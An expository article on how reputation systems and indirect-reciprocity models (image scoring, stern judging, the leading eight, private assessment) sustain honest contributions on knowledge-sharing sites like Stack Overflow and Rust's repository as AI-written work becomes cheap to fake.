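# Reputation systems for honest knowledge sharing among people and AI

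## How reputation keeps contributors honest, and how it can be faked

A reputation system collects evidence of how people have behaved and passes it on to others who have to decide whether to trust them. Village gossip, seller ratings on eBay and the points that programmers earn on an advice forum all work this way. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* (Giardini, Balliet and colleagues, 2021) defines a reputation broadly, as a set of evaluations that people hold about someone's qualities. Reputation systems matter most where strangers pool what they know. A contributor, meaning any person or AI system that adds claims, answers, code or ratings to a shared pool, often has no employer or contract to keep the work careful, and a reader may have only the contributor's record to judge by. AI systems now write some of these contributions, and they make it easy to produce work that looks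 careful, praise that looks sincere and accounts that look like separate people. The question is which ways of judging contributors still reward honest work when all of these are easy to fake.

### The cost of checking an answer

On Stack Overflow, programmers answer one another's questions for free. When someone asks why a program crashes, a contributor who knows the area can write a likely fix in a minute or two. Checking that the fix works takes longer, because the contributor has to reproduce the crash, apply the change, run the program again, and perhaps read the documentation. Suppose the time spent checking, *c*, is 20 minutes, and the time a checked answer saves the reader, *b*, is two hours. Checking then saves the two of them 100 minutes overall, even though the contributor loses 20.

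Game theorists call this the donation game. A donor may pay *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*, or may do nothing, in which case neither gains. If contributors A and B each have a question for the other, A's payoffs in minutes look like this:

| | B checks | B skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | 100 (*b* − *c*) | −20 (−*c*) |
| A skips the check | 120 (*b*) | 0 |

Whatever B does, A saves 20 minutes by skipping. The same is true for B, so both skip and get nothing, when they could have had 100 each. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* gives the same table in general form, for any *b* larger than *c*.

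Stack Overflow's moderators banned ChatGPT's output five days after OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022, and the ban still stood in July 2026. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) gives reasons that closely fit the game. AI answers were very easy to produce and looked as if they might be good, many of the people posting them lacked the expertise or willingness to check them, and spotting a bad one often took a detailed read by an expert. Thousands of these answers overwhelmed the site's volunteers. The policy's complaint about error rates dates from the models of 2022, but its complaint about unchecked answers would apply to a much better model too, as long as readers cannot tell which answers somebody has checked.

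### Repayment by third parties

Two programmers who answer each other's questions every week have a relationship of direct reciprocity, and each can stop helping if the other gets careless. On a large forum, the person who asks a question will probably never be able to repay the person who answers it. Indirect reciprocity covers this case, since people who help others get help from third parties. According to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, direct reciprocity draws on one individual's memories of another, while indirect reciprocity draws on the collective memory of a group. That collective memory can be wrong, and people can tamper with it.

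Turning that memory into cooperation takes two rules. An observer uses an assessment rule to decide whether an action earns a good or bad reputation. A contributor uses an action rule to decide whom to help, given those reputations. For example, "vote down an answer that fails when you run it" is part of an assessment rule, while "review code from people in good standing and ignore the rest" is an action rule. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* sets out the four action rules possible with only two reputations: help everyone, help nobody, help only those in good standing, or help only those in bad standing. A contributor who helps only those in good standing is called a discriminator. Discriminators do the enforcing, because a bad reputation has no consequences until somebody acts on it.

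Observers who follow different assessment rules can judge the same conduct in opposite ways. Suppose a discriminator refuses to help a known cheat. An observer who looks only at the refusal will think worse of the discriminator, while one who also checks the cheat's standing may excuse the refusal. Much of the mathematical work on reputation concerns which of these judgments sustains cooperation. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) uses "social norm" for the two rules together, while many other papers use it for the assessment rule alone.

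Glynatsi and colleagues build their analysis on one quantity, the long-run advantage in payoff that a person with a good reputation has over a person with a bad one. Call it *V*. Suppose observers mark a checked answer good and an unchecked one bad, except that with probability *μ* they assign the opposite mark (an assessment error). Checking then earns a good mark with probability 1 − *μ*, and skipping earns one with probability *μ*. The effort of checking therefore buys an extra 1 − 2*μ* of a chance at good standing, and it pays when

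(1 − 2*μ*)*V* > *c*.

If *c* is 20 minutes and one mark in ten is wrong, good standing has to be worth more than 25 minutes for checking to be worthwhile. If four marks in ten are wrong, it has to be worth more than 100 minutes. If five in ten are wrong, the marks carry no information, and checking is never worthwhile, however much people value their reputations. A cheat who can corrupt enough of the marks can therefore remove this incentive to be honest.

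### Incentive and information

The inequality covers only reputation's use as an incentive to behave well, but people also use reputation to find out who is competent. *Seller Reputation*, a survey of the economics by Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), separates these two uses with the example of a consultant. A client may not know how able the consultant is or see how hard the consultant works, and the consultant can change only the effort. Both vary in most real cases. If only ability varied, clients would learn about it from past results. If only effort varied, there would be no hidden trait to learn about, and a reputation would be the clients' expectation that the consultant will work hard to avoid losing future business.

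Evidence from eBay suggests that ratings can do more to give sellers an incentive to behave well than to sort good sellers from bad. In *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2013) studied what happened when buyers' ratings there became less strategically biased. Bad sellers did not leave any faster, as they should have if ratings mainly worked by sorting. But buyers became more satisfied, above all with sellers who had been rated poorly, and the economists conclude that those sellers found it cheaper to improve than to quit. However, eBay buyers can check the quality of a purchase by inspecting it, which readers of expert advice usually cannot do.

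AI has most visibly damaged reputation's job of informing people. Jynn Nelson wrote the policy on AI-written code for the main code repository of Rust, a programming language that volunteers help to maintain. Nelson's *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026) explains that a polished, well-tested pull request (a proposed change to the code) used to show that its author had put in time and understood the work, and reviewers treated that author as worth mentoring. Polish no longer shows effort, understanding or any likelihood that the author will stay, and if an autonomous agent submitted the pull request, there may be nobody to mentor.

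Skilled contributors seem to make more effort to show what they know when a site restricts AI content. *Unraveling the Impact* compares Stack Overflow after its ban on AI content with a programming board on Reddit. Answers on Stack Overflow became longer and more complex and received more upvotes. In a separate experiment with 440 participants, contributors made a point of displaying their knowledge when the rules restricted AI content. After the ban, Stack Overflow also had fewer questions and answers, and apparently fewer first-time contributors. The upvotes don't show that answers became more accurate, because a long answer can impress readers without being more likely to be right.

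Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months. *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (InfrastructureNews, 2026) reports his finding that high-reputation users left at an accelerating rate after generative AI became widespread, closing the gap with less established users, who had always tended to leave sooner. Ching attributes this to "signal compression", in which experts stop contributing once their work looks the same as everyone else's. That may well be right, but the timing of departures isn't enough to establish why people left, and experts also have less to do on a site where fewer people ask questions.

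### Where the donation game fits badly

In the standard model, everyone can see whether the donor helped, but a reader of a technical answer may not learn that the advice was bad until months later, if ever. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis treat experts as a special case for this reason. Even after the transaction, the client may be unable to tell whether the outcome was good or bad, so the expert is tempted to say what the client expects to hear. It is even harder to see whether a contributor checked an answer, because the checking happens in private. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2015), in *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*, model "hypocritical" strategies that cooperate when many people are watching and try to defect unnoticed in private. A contributor who writes courteous, well-formatted answers but never runs the code resembles these strategies.

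The game also has only one recipient, while an answer on a public site may have thousands of readers. The author incurs *c* once and the benefit multiplies, which gives the community more reason to check answers but gives the author nothing more. A donor can punish a recipient in bad standing by refusing to help, but nobody can withhold a public answer from selected readers, so discriminators have to use votes, privileges and their willingness to review. Takács, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, report that reputation scores can lose their power to foster cooperation when people cooperate in groups instead of pairs, or when the scores belong to groups instead of individuals.

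In the donation game, a defector only fails to help the recipient, but a reader who trusts a false answer can end up worse off than before. *How online misinformation works* (2025) points out that lies and honest mistakes affect a person's reputation differently, yet the two can be worded identically. People also judge competence and morality separately, according to Giardini and colleagues, while a points total combines them. Unchecked AI text falls somewhere between a lie and an honest mistake. Nelson thinks most people who submit AI-written pull requests believe they are helping, so they are not lying, but they have not put in the 20 minutes of work either.

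### Three places where deception enters

*Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* attributes misinformation about reputations to incomplete observation, error and deception. It defines deception as misleading a receiver to one's own advantage, intentionally or not. This definition suits AI contributions, where intent is often unclear. On a platform, a contribution can be deceptive, and so can others' reports about its author or the identity behind the account.

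The basic way to fake a contribution is to submit plausible text without checking it. Rust's reviewers received pull requests whose descriptions cited, as verification, the output of a command that looks for little more than stray spaces and leftover merge markers. Scoring schemes can reward such contributions. According to *What is reputation?*, the help page for Stack Internal, which Stack Overflow sells to companies, an answer's author gains 10 points for each upvote and loses 2 for each downvote, so an answer gains points overall if more than one voter in six upvotes it. The voter also loses a point for each downvote, so someone who checks an answer for everyone's benefit and votes it down loses a point as well as the time spent checking.

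Researchers use "gossip" to mean any report about a third party's conduct or standing, including reviews and ratings. A false report can ruin an honest contributor or promote a bad one. People can also organise false reports through collusion, where a group agrees to rate its members up or outsiders down. Takács and colleagues note that people can buy "fake" reputation without cooperating at all, and that listeners defend themselves by giving more credit to gossip from several independent sources. A language model could undercut that defence. Someone who wanted to discredit a rival maintainer could have it write 50 complaints with different tones, grievances and spelling mistakes, so that they seem to come from different people.

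One party can run several accounts to multiply its influence, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. It can also drop an account with a bad reputation and start again under a new one, which is called whitewashing. In the Python programming language's forum thread *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, a participant warned that users and bots could post AI answers to build trust and later use it to spread spam. A later post in the thread reports that the user whose AI answer had started the discussion went on to copy old Stack Overflow questions, lightly paraphrased, with a link to a site the user was promoting. The moderators permanently banned that account. How much a ban hurts depends on what the user loses by starting again with a new account. Under the Stack Internal scheme, everyone starts with one point and nobody can fall below one, so the score alone doesn't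 distinguish an account reduced to the minimum from a new one.

### What AI changes

All of these frauds are older than language models, but AI has made them easier. Let *c* be the effort of checking an answer and *f* the effort of making an unchecked answer look checked. A cheat saves *c* − *f*, which was little when faking a convincing answer took nearly as long as verifying one. As AI pushes *f* towards zero and leaves much of *c* in place, the saving grows to almost all the effort of checking. AI also makes it easier to fake a plausible review, or the months of ordinary posts that make an account look established.

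Fakes that take little effort to produce also arrive in large numbers, and the number of reviewers doesn't grow to match. A good assessment rule is of little use if nobody has time to apply it. Rust's main repository had 1,281 open pull requests in August 2026. Long before AI, the project had more people willing to write code than to review it, and Nelson says the new tools are making the shortage of reviewers worse.

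Correlated error is a subtler problem because it can occur without dishonesty. If three reviewers each miss a given kind of bug one time in ten, and their misses are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If all three rely on copies of one model, and the copies fail on the same cases, all three will miss it one time in ten, even though the record still shows three approvals. Copies with different instructions and tools will fall somewhere between these extremes, and the more independent their errors are, the more an extra AI reviewer helps.

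### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied the problem using mathematical models, experiments, platform records and designs for new infrastructure. Mathematicians can derive exactly when honest conduct is advantageous, but only under their assumptions, which usually include a publicly shared record and truthful gossip. Experimenters can change one condition and observe how people or AI agents respond. However, most gossip experiments have tested only the threat of gossip or given participants no reason to lie, a gap that *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* stresses.

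Studying working platforms provides real stakes and huge samples, but the causes of changes are hard to separate. New questions on Stack Overflow fell from 207,000 in March 2014 to 1,304 in July 2026. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), an article in a Chinese business outlet, attributes the decline to both AI tools and years of strict moderation that drove newcomers away. The monthly totals alone can't show how much each contributed.

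Engineers propose to make some kinds of faking harder with proof that an account belongs to a distinct person, or with provenance, a checkable record of who or what made a piece of content and how it was changed. A provenance record can establish that a particular model wrote an answer, but somebody still has to run any code in the answer to find out whether it works.

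## Models with one shared record: which assessment rules sustain cooperation

The simplest mathematical models of reputation assume a shared record that lists each contributor as being in good or bad standing. Everyone can look it up, and nobody disputes it. A forum that shows every visitor the same points total for each contributor comes fairly close. Observers in these models make mistakes but don't lie, which makes it easier to see what each assessment rule does by itself.

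In the standard set-up, a very large population plays the donation game many times. Each round, chance picks two people, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor helps or refuses, and the donor's standing changes according to the assessment rule. An observer who looks at the action and at the recipient's standing has four cases to judge, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, list all 16 and treat these four as a family:

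| Assessment rule | Donor helps someone good | Donor refuses someone good | Donor helps someone bad | Donor refuses someone bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

The four rules differ only in how they treat recipients in bad standing, and that difference decides whether cooperation lasts. The usual test is evolutionary stability. A population in which everyone follows the same action rule is stable if any rare newcomer who follows a different action rule earns less than the rest.

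### Image scoring and the c/b condition

Under image scoring, helping earns a good mark and refusing earns a bad one, whoever the recipient is. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, showed that helping strangers can benefit the helper by making them look like a valuable member of the community. In their model, this requires the probability *q* of knowing a recipient's reputation to exceed *c*/*b*, where *c* is what the helper gives up and *b* is what the recipient gains.

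To see where the condition comes from, suppose that everyone is a discriminator and that donors give unknown recipients the benefit of the doubt. Each discriminator gives one checked answer for every one received, and so gains *b* − *c*. Someone who never checks anything gets help only from donors who don't know their record, and so gains (1 − *q*)*b*. Discriminators gain more when *b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*.

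If a check takes 20 minutes and saves the reader 120, *q* has to be above one in six for honest contributors to do better than cheats. When donors know the record half the time, a cheat gains 60 minutes and an honest contributor gains 100. When they know it only one time in ten, the cheat gains 108, more than the honest contributor. A site can publish every score and still have a low *q*, because many readers arrive from a search engine and never look at the author's profile.

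### Why image scoring undermines itself

That comparison leaves out contributors who help everybody, who make image scoring fail. Suppose a discriminator gets a request from a known cheat. Refusing saves 20 minutes, but observers see only the refusal and mark the discriminator bad. Glynatsi and colleagues show that *V*, the long-run advantage of good standing, is exactly *b* here. The bad mark lasts until the discriminator next acts as a donor, and on average the discriminator is a recipient once before then. Refusing therefore saves 20 minutes but loses an answer worth 120, so helping the cheat would have been better by 100 minutes.

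Every other discriminator is in the same position. As they switch to helping everyone, a bad reputation no longer keeps anyone from getting help, and people who never check their answers can become more common.

The main theorem of Glynatsi and colleagues makes the problem precise. Let *D* be the chance of a good mark after helping minus the chance after refusing. A donor does best to help when *DV* > *c* and to refuse when *DV* < *c*. Discriminators are therefore stable only if *DV* > *c* when the recipient is good and *DV* < *c* when the recipient is bad. Under image scoring, *D* is the same in both cases, so no values of *b* and *c* can satisfy both conditions.

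Mistakes would wear the system down even if discriminators stuck to their rule on principle. One wrong mark leads to a refusal, which earns the refuser a bad mark, which leads to another refusal. If observers assign the wrong mark with probability *μ*, the share *h* of people in good standing settles where

*h* = *h*(1 − *μ*) + (1 − *h*)*μ*,

and the only solution is one half. An error rate of 1% is enough to put half the population in bad standing eventually. Starting from a population in which everyone is good, a quarter are in bad standing by the time each person has been a donor about 35 times.

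Observers could mark some refusals as good. If they do so with probability 1 − *c*/((1 − 2*μ*)*b*), which is about 83% in the example with 1% errors, helping and refusing give exactly the same payoff. Glynatsi and colleagues call rules with this property equalizers. A discriminator can then refuse a cheat without lowering its own payoff, but cheating doesn't lower a cheat's payoff either, so nothing stops the population from drifting towards dishonesty.

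### Excusing a justified refusal

Simple standing and stern judging solve the problem by making observers check the recipient's standing. Researchers call these second-order rules. Image scoring is a first-order rule because it depends only on the donor's action. Under simple standing, a donor who meets a cheat gets a good mark either way, so refusing to help saves 20 minutes without hurting the donor's standing. Under stern judging, a donor who helps the cheat spends 20 minutes and usually loses good standing too, an expected loss of about 138 minutes with a 1% error rate. Refusals no longer spread under either rule. A contributor wrongly marked bad can regain good standing at the next turn as donor, and about 99% of people are in good standing at any time.

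Shunning also removes the temptation to help cheats, but it does so by giving a bad mark to any donor who meets one, whether or not the donor helps. On a forum, this would mean marking down everybody who replies to a known spammer, including the person who replies to warn others. The share of people in good standing falls to one half, as it does under image scoring. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki find that shunning can keep out people who never help but can't achieve full cooperation.

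Errors raise the benefit that cooperation needs. Glynatsi and colleagues show that simple standing and stern judging are both stable when

*b*/*c* > 1 / [(1 − 2*μ*)(1 − *μ*ₑ)(1 − *ε*)].

Here *μ*ₑ is the chance that someone who means to help fails to, and *ε* is the chance that observers mistake a refusal for help. The model includes *ε* partly because defectors have a reason to misrepresent what they did, so an unchecked answer that passes for a checked one counts as the second kind of error.

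Suppose one mark in ten is wrong and nobody fails by accident. If a 20-minute check saves the reader 120 minutes, honest checking remains the best choice until the share of fakes that fool observers, *ε*, reaches 79%. If the check saves only 30 minutes, the limit is 17%. Reputation can therefore sustain honest checking despite more undetected faking when the check saves much more time than it takes. As AI makes fakes more convincing, *ε* rises towards 1 and the benefit needed to sustain honest checking grows without limit.

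The two rules have the same threshold, which is a little surprising because many simulation studies had ranked stern judging first. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that stern judging has an advantage because deviators lose more under it than under simple standing.

A community can't withhold public answers from cheats, so it may need costly punishment, which the same analysis covers. A donor gives up *α* to take *β* away from the recipient. If good donors punish people in bad standing as well as withholding help, and errors are rare, good standing becomes worth *b* + *β* instead of *b*. Cooperation is then stable as long as *b* + *β* exceeds both *c* and *α*. When a moderator spends ten minutes suspending a cheat's voting rights, those ten minutes are *α*. If cheats can still read everything, the loss of *β* is the only deterrent.

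### The leading eight

In papers published in 2004 and 2006, the biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for every rule that could sustain cooperation. They considered third-order rules, which let observers also take into account the donor's own previous standing. An observer then has eight cases to judge, giving 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules, and a donor has four situations to act in, giving 2⁴ = 16 action rules. This makes 256 × 16 = 4,096 combinations, following the general counting formula in *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations* (Murase, Kim and Baek, 2021). About half of these duplicate the others with the words "good" and "bad" swapped.

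Ohtsuki and Iwasa looked for combinations that produce almost full cooperation when errors are rare and that no other action rule can invade. Eight qualified over a broad range of benefits and costs, and researchers have called them the leading eight ever since. Simple standing and stern judging, each paired with discriminators, are the only two that ignore the donor's own standing. All eight fit this pattern:

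| Donor's standing | Recipient's standing | What the donor should do | Mark for doing it | Mark for doing the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuse | Good | Either |
| Bad | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Depends on the marks | Either | Either |

Three marks can be either good or bad, which gives 2³ = 8 rules. Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, derive the fixed entries one by one. Good donors have to refuse bad recipients, because otherwise good and bad people would receive the same help and nobody would have a reason to protect a reputation. They also have to keep their good standing when they refuse. If they lost it, the rule would essentially be image scoring, according to Murase and colleagues. People in bad standing must be able to regain good standing by helping someone good. The last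 row hardly matters, since two people in bad standing seldom meet. If 1% of people are bad, it happens in one encounter in 10,000.

A more lenient group of rules, which Murase and Hilbe call the secondary sixteen, also sustains cooperation, but under a stricter condition. People in bad standing are supposed to refuse even a good recipient, and they regain good standing by doing so, much as a suspended user gets an account back when the suspension ends. A cheat who loses standing misses out on *b* but also avoids the next *c*, so good standing is worth only *b* − *c*. That has to exceed the *c* saved by cheating, so the rules require *b* > 2*c* instead of *b* > *c*. For example, a 20-minute check would have to save the reader more than 40 minutes.

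Few platforms sort people into just two classes. Murase and colleagues used a supercomputer to repeat the search with a third label, "neutral", testing about 33 billion combinations. More than two million sustained cooperation at every benefit-to-cost ratio tested between 1.1 and 10. All of these punished defectors and gave them a way to recover, though the details were looser than in the leading eight. Under some rules, punishers lost some standing, and under others, offenders could recover only in stages. When reputation is a points total with thousands of possible values, there are still far too many possible rules to search exhaustively.

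### How a community shuts out a lone defector

A newcomer who would prefer not to check answers joins a population of discriminators who use stern judging. In this example, *c* is 20 minutes, *b* is 120 minutes, and errors are ignored for now.

1. Someone in good standing asks a question. The newcomer posts an unchecked answer and saves 20 minutes.
2. The recipient was good, so observers have no excuse to accept. They mark the newcomer bad.
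3. The newcomer asks a question, and a donor in good standing refuses to help. The newcomer misses an answer worth 120 minutes, while the donor saves 20.
4. Observers see that the recipient was in bad standing and leave the donor's good standing alone. Other people go on helping the donor, so the refusals stop with the newcomer.
5. At the next turn as donor, the newcomer can spend 20 minutes on a proper check and return to good standing, having lost 100 minutes overall. Skipping again means more refusals.

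With 1% of marks wrong, someone who never helps is in good standing about 2% of the time, half because of observers' mistakes and half because refusing to help people in bad standing looks justified. The defector receives an average of 2.4 minutes of benefit per question asked, while an honest contributor nets 99 minutes for each question asked and answered.

This result depends on the defector being alone. Universal defection is also stable, because when nobody helps anybody, good standing brings no benefit and a single honest contributor only loses 20 minutes. The proofs show that an honest community can resist a rare cheat, but not that such a community will form or that it can withstand thousands of automated accounts arriving together. Glynatsi and colleagues leave to future work the study of populations in which several action rules are common.

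### Agents that learn from their own rewards

Evolutionary models assume that successful strategies spread because people copy them or because their users have more offspring. Many AI agents learn by reinforcement instead, repeating whatever has brought them the most reward. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked out when such agents learn to cooperate. Each agent estimates the total future reward of helping and of refusing in each situation, usually picks the action with the higher estimate, and corrects its estimates afterwards. The agent values a reward one step later *γ* times as much, where *γ*, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1.

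Under image scoring, helping good recipients and refusing bad ones is stable if and only if *γq* > *c*/*b*. This is Nowak and Sigmund's condition, *q* > *c*/*b*, with later rewards discounted by *γ*. When *c*/*b* is 1/6, an agent that halves the value of each later reward needs to know reputations more than one time in three, instead of one in six. However, Geng and colleagues fixed the agents to refuse everyone in bad standing and let them learn only how to treat good recipients. The agents couldn't learn that helping bad recipients protects their own score, so the result doesn't show that image scoring would be stable if they could.

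More usefully, they found that when agents almost always know each other's reputations, all of the leading eight are stable if *γ* > *c*/*b*. In simulations, agents that began by always defecting could reach each of the eight, because they learned from small samples of experience in which helping sometimes looked better by chance.

The main simulation of image scoring used 100 agents with *b* = 5, *c* = 1, *q* = 0.9 and *γ* = 0.999. Here *γq* is 0.90, well above the threshold of 0.20, so the simulation shows cooperation under easy conditions, not near the limit. The agents are small tables of numbers, and the experimenter sets *γ* directly. The appropriate value is much less clear for a language model that somebody starts up for one pull request and then shuts down. Such an agent may have no future turns, in which case the incentive has to reach the person or company running it.

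### Groups in place of pairs

*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the donation game with a public goods game to model help that reaches several people at once. Each member of a group may contribute *c* to a common pool. The total is multiplied by *R*, and everyone gets an equal share whether or not they contributed. With three people and *R* = 2, someone who contributes 30 minutes creates 60 minutes of benefit, 20 for each member, and ends up 10 minutes worse off while the others gain 20 each.

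Wei and colleagues tested all 262,144 combinations of assessment and action rules for groups of three, with each kind of error occurring at a rate of 2%. They found 656 stable combinations that sustained some cooperation when *R* was 2, 250 when it was 1.5, and 128 when it was 1.1. Those 128 kept more than 90% of the greatest possible payoff, and all of them follow a principle the paper calls "all good, help; one bad, halt". Under this principle, a group member in good standing contributes when both others are good and withholds when exactly one is bad.

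Free riders do better than contributors if people withhold only when everyone else in their group is bad. The first free rider in an honest community always meets groups in which the others are good, and under this rule those people keep contributing. The principle also held in groups of four.

Groups can also get stuck with almost everyone in bad standing. This happens under 12 of the 128 combinations if the share of people with good reputations falls below a tipping point. In all 12, people in bad standing find it very hard to recover when few partners have good reputations. The examples of collapse combined a 5% rate of wrongful bad marks with a 0.01% rate of wrongful good ones. When Wei and colleagues varied this imbalance for one set of rules, groups no longer got stuck once wrongful bad marks were no more than about 20 times as common as wrongful good ones. A campaign of false accusations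 could make wrongful bad marks far more common than wrongful good ones.

This game resembles publishing a claim to many readers more than the donation game does, because the contributor can't choose who benefits. But its remedy of withholding work is poorly suited to a large readership. If 2% of people are in bad standing, a contributor has at least one bad partner about 4% of the time with two partners and 64% of the time with 50. A page with thousands of readers would almost always have at least one. Withholding work makes more sense for a few people who jointly maintain a software library or an encyclopedia article.

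In late 2025, Wei and colleagues also asked two language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge actions in the three-person game. Given only the rules and the players' standings, both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding, much as image scoring does. When the prompt described the leading eight or explained the need to deter free riding, the models more often excused withholding from two bad partners. When only one partner was bad, they excused it in only a minority of cases. Newer models may judge differently, but a platform that lets a model assess contributors should test whether it penalises justified refusals, since that would discourage the people who enforce the rules.

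### What the proofs assume

All of these models assume a shared record. Le and Baek (2025) point out in *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* that many of the leading eight, including stern judging, fail when observers form their own opinions, though Fujimoto and Ohtsuki show that simple standing can survive. The models also don't explain how observers' separate reports become one accepted verdict.

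The observers are honest too. They have no rivals to mark down or friends to promote, so the model doesn't include anyone like a reviewer who votes against a competitor's correct answer. In the stability tests, newcomers can change how they act but not how the community judges.

Errors in these models are random, and the cleanest results require them to be rare. Most of the models assume that everyone is equally likely to make or suffer an error, though Le and Baek make some observers more careless than others. But a cheat can exploit errors deliberately, by submitting many AI-written answers, noticing which kinds get through, and concentrating on those. Reviewers who catch 95% of fakes overall might then catch hardly any of that person's later fakes.

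Finally, the models assume that each person keeps a single identity. In the running example, a contributor who skips a check saves 20 minutes and risks losing an answer worth 120 minutes. If a new account starts in good standing and takes five minutes to open, the contributor can skip the check, abandon the marked account and still be 15 minutes ahead. Stern judging can't deter this, however accurately observers apply it.

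## Models with private opinions and mistakes: which assessment rules survive

Many people who judge contributors have no shared record. Two maintainers of different software projects may hold opposite opinions of the same contributor because they remember different patches. Models of private assessment give every observer a separate opinion of everyone else. The observers are still honest and all follow the same assessment rule, but a few mistakes can ruin rules that work almost perfectly with a shared record.

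### Kinds of mistake

Le and Baek distinguish three kinds of mistake. In an assessment error, the observer forms the opposite opinion to the one the rule prescribes, perhaps by mixing up two contributors with similar usernames. In a perception error, the observer misreads the action, taking an unchecked answer for a checked one or the reverse. In an execution error, the contributor fails to carry out the action they intended, for example by trying to check an answer but testing it on the wrong version of the software.

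These mistakes have different effects. Under simple standing, an observer who thinks badly of the recipient approves of the donor whether or not the donor helps. Misreading the action therefore does no harm, but an assessment error still produces a wrong opinion. After an execution error, observers who see the same failed answer and agree about the person who asked will also agree about whoever gave it. Assessment and perception errors happen separately to each observer, so they create disagreement, which causes most of the harm in these models.

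### How one mistake spreads

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki illustrate the problem with three people who start out thinking well of one another. In forum terms, B gives C a properly checked answer, but A misjudges it and decides B is a cheat. When B next asks a question, A refuses to help. A believes the refusal is justified, but B and C consider B honest, so they now think badly of A for refusing. One mistake has produced three wrong opinions, two of them held by people who applied the rule correctly.

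Suppose that D, who missed the episode, helps A. Under simple standing, everyone approves of D. Those who think A is honest see D helping an honest person, and those who think A is a cheat accept any treatment of a cheat. The disagreement about A doesn't spread to D. Under stern judging, those who think A is a cheat disapprove of D for helping, and those who think A is honest would have disapproved if D had refused, so people who disagree about A will also disagree about D whatever D does.

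Uchida and Sasaki (2013) proved in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* that under stern-judging, a small rate of private error, or some people missing some interactions, is enough to leave observers thinking well of exactly half of the population, at random. They also simulated 100 people who began with good opinions of everyone, misjudged 1% of the actions they saw and missed 1% of interactions. After 50 interactions, almost everybody still agreed about almost everybody. After 5,000, or about 50 turns as donor for each person, opinions were completely disordered.

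### Four rules with one mistake in a hundred

Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024), in *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity*, provide equations that make it possible to compare the four rules exactly. Suppose that everyone is a discriminator and nobody makes execution errors. Each observer judges a donor on a separately chosen interaction, so two observers' opinions of the same person are independent. Let *r* be the share of good opinions, meaning the chance that a random observer thinks well of a random person. The donor and the observer each have an opinion of the recipient, which gives four cases:

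| | Observer thinks the recipient is good | Observer thinks the recipient is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Donor thinks the recipient is good, and helps | *r*² | *r*(1 − *r*) |
| Donor thinks the recipient is bad, and refuses | *r*(1 − *r*) | (1 − *r*)² |

Let *d* be the total chance of the cases in which the rule tells the observer to disapprove. An observer who makes assessment errors at rate *μ* ends up with a bad opinion either by disapproving correctly or by approving wrongly, so in the long run

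1 − *r* = *d*(1 − *μ*) + (1 − *d*)*μ*.

Under simple standing, the observer should disapprove only when the donor refuses someone the observer thinks is good, so *d* = *r*(1 − *r*). With *μ* at 1%, the equation becomes

0.98*r*² − 1.98*r* + 0.99 = 0.

Its only solution between 0 and 1 is *r* = 0.909. With a shared record, the donor and the observer always agree about the recipient, so refusals never look unjustified, *d* is zero and *r* is 0.99. The same steps give the results for the other rules:

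| Assessment rule | *d*, private opinions | *r*, private opinions | *d*, shared record | *r*, shared record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | *r*(1 − *r*) | 0.91 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Stern judging | 2*r*(1 − *r*) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Image scoring | 1 − *r* | 0.50 | 1 − *r* | 0.50 |
| Shunning | 1 − *r*² | 0.01 | 1 − *r* | 0.50 |

Image scoring gives the same result either way, because observers ignore the recipient. Shunning does worst because a donor earns a good mark only when the donor and the observer both think well of the recipient, which soon becomes rare. Morsky and colleagues proved that opinions under each of these rules settle at a single level, regardless of how much trust the community starts with.

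Stern judging falls to one half for any nonzero *μ*, and observers then can't tell cheats from honest people. In the running example, where a check takes 20 minutes and saves the reader 120, someone who never checks receives 60 minutes of benefit per question asked. A discriminator receives the same 60 but uses 10 minutes helping others, for a net gain of 50.

Simple standing survives but magnifies mistakes. At a 1% error rate, about 9% of opinions are bad, and nine in ten of those come from refusals that looked unjustified rather than from new errors by the observer. The share of bad opinions is roughly the square root of the error rate, so halving that share requires cutting the error rate to about a quarter.

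### Watching the same interaction

These figures depend on who observes each interaction. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, assume that everyone watches every interaction and forms a separate, fallible opinion of it. With a 1% error rate, their formulas put the share of good opinions under simple standing at 98%, instead of 91%. If A wrongly refuses to help B, everyone sees it and nearly everyone thinks worse of A. Because people agree about A, the next person to refuse A looks justified. Under stern judging, the share of good opinions still settles at one half.

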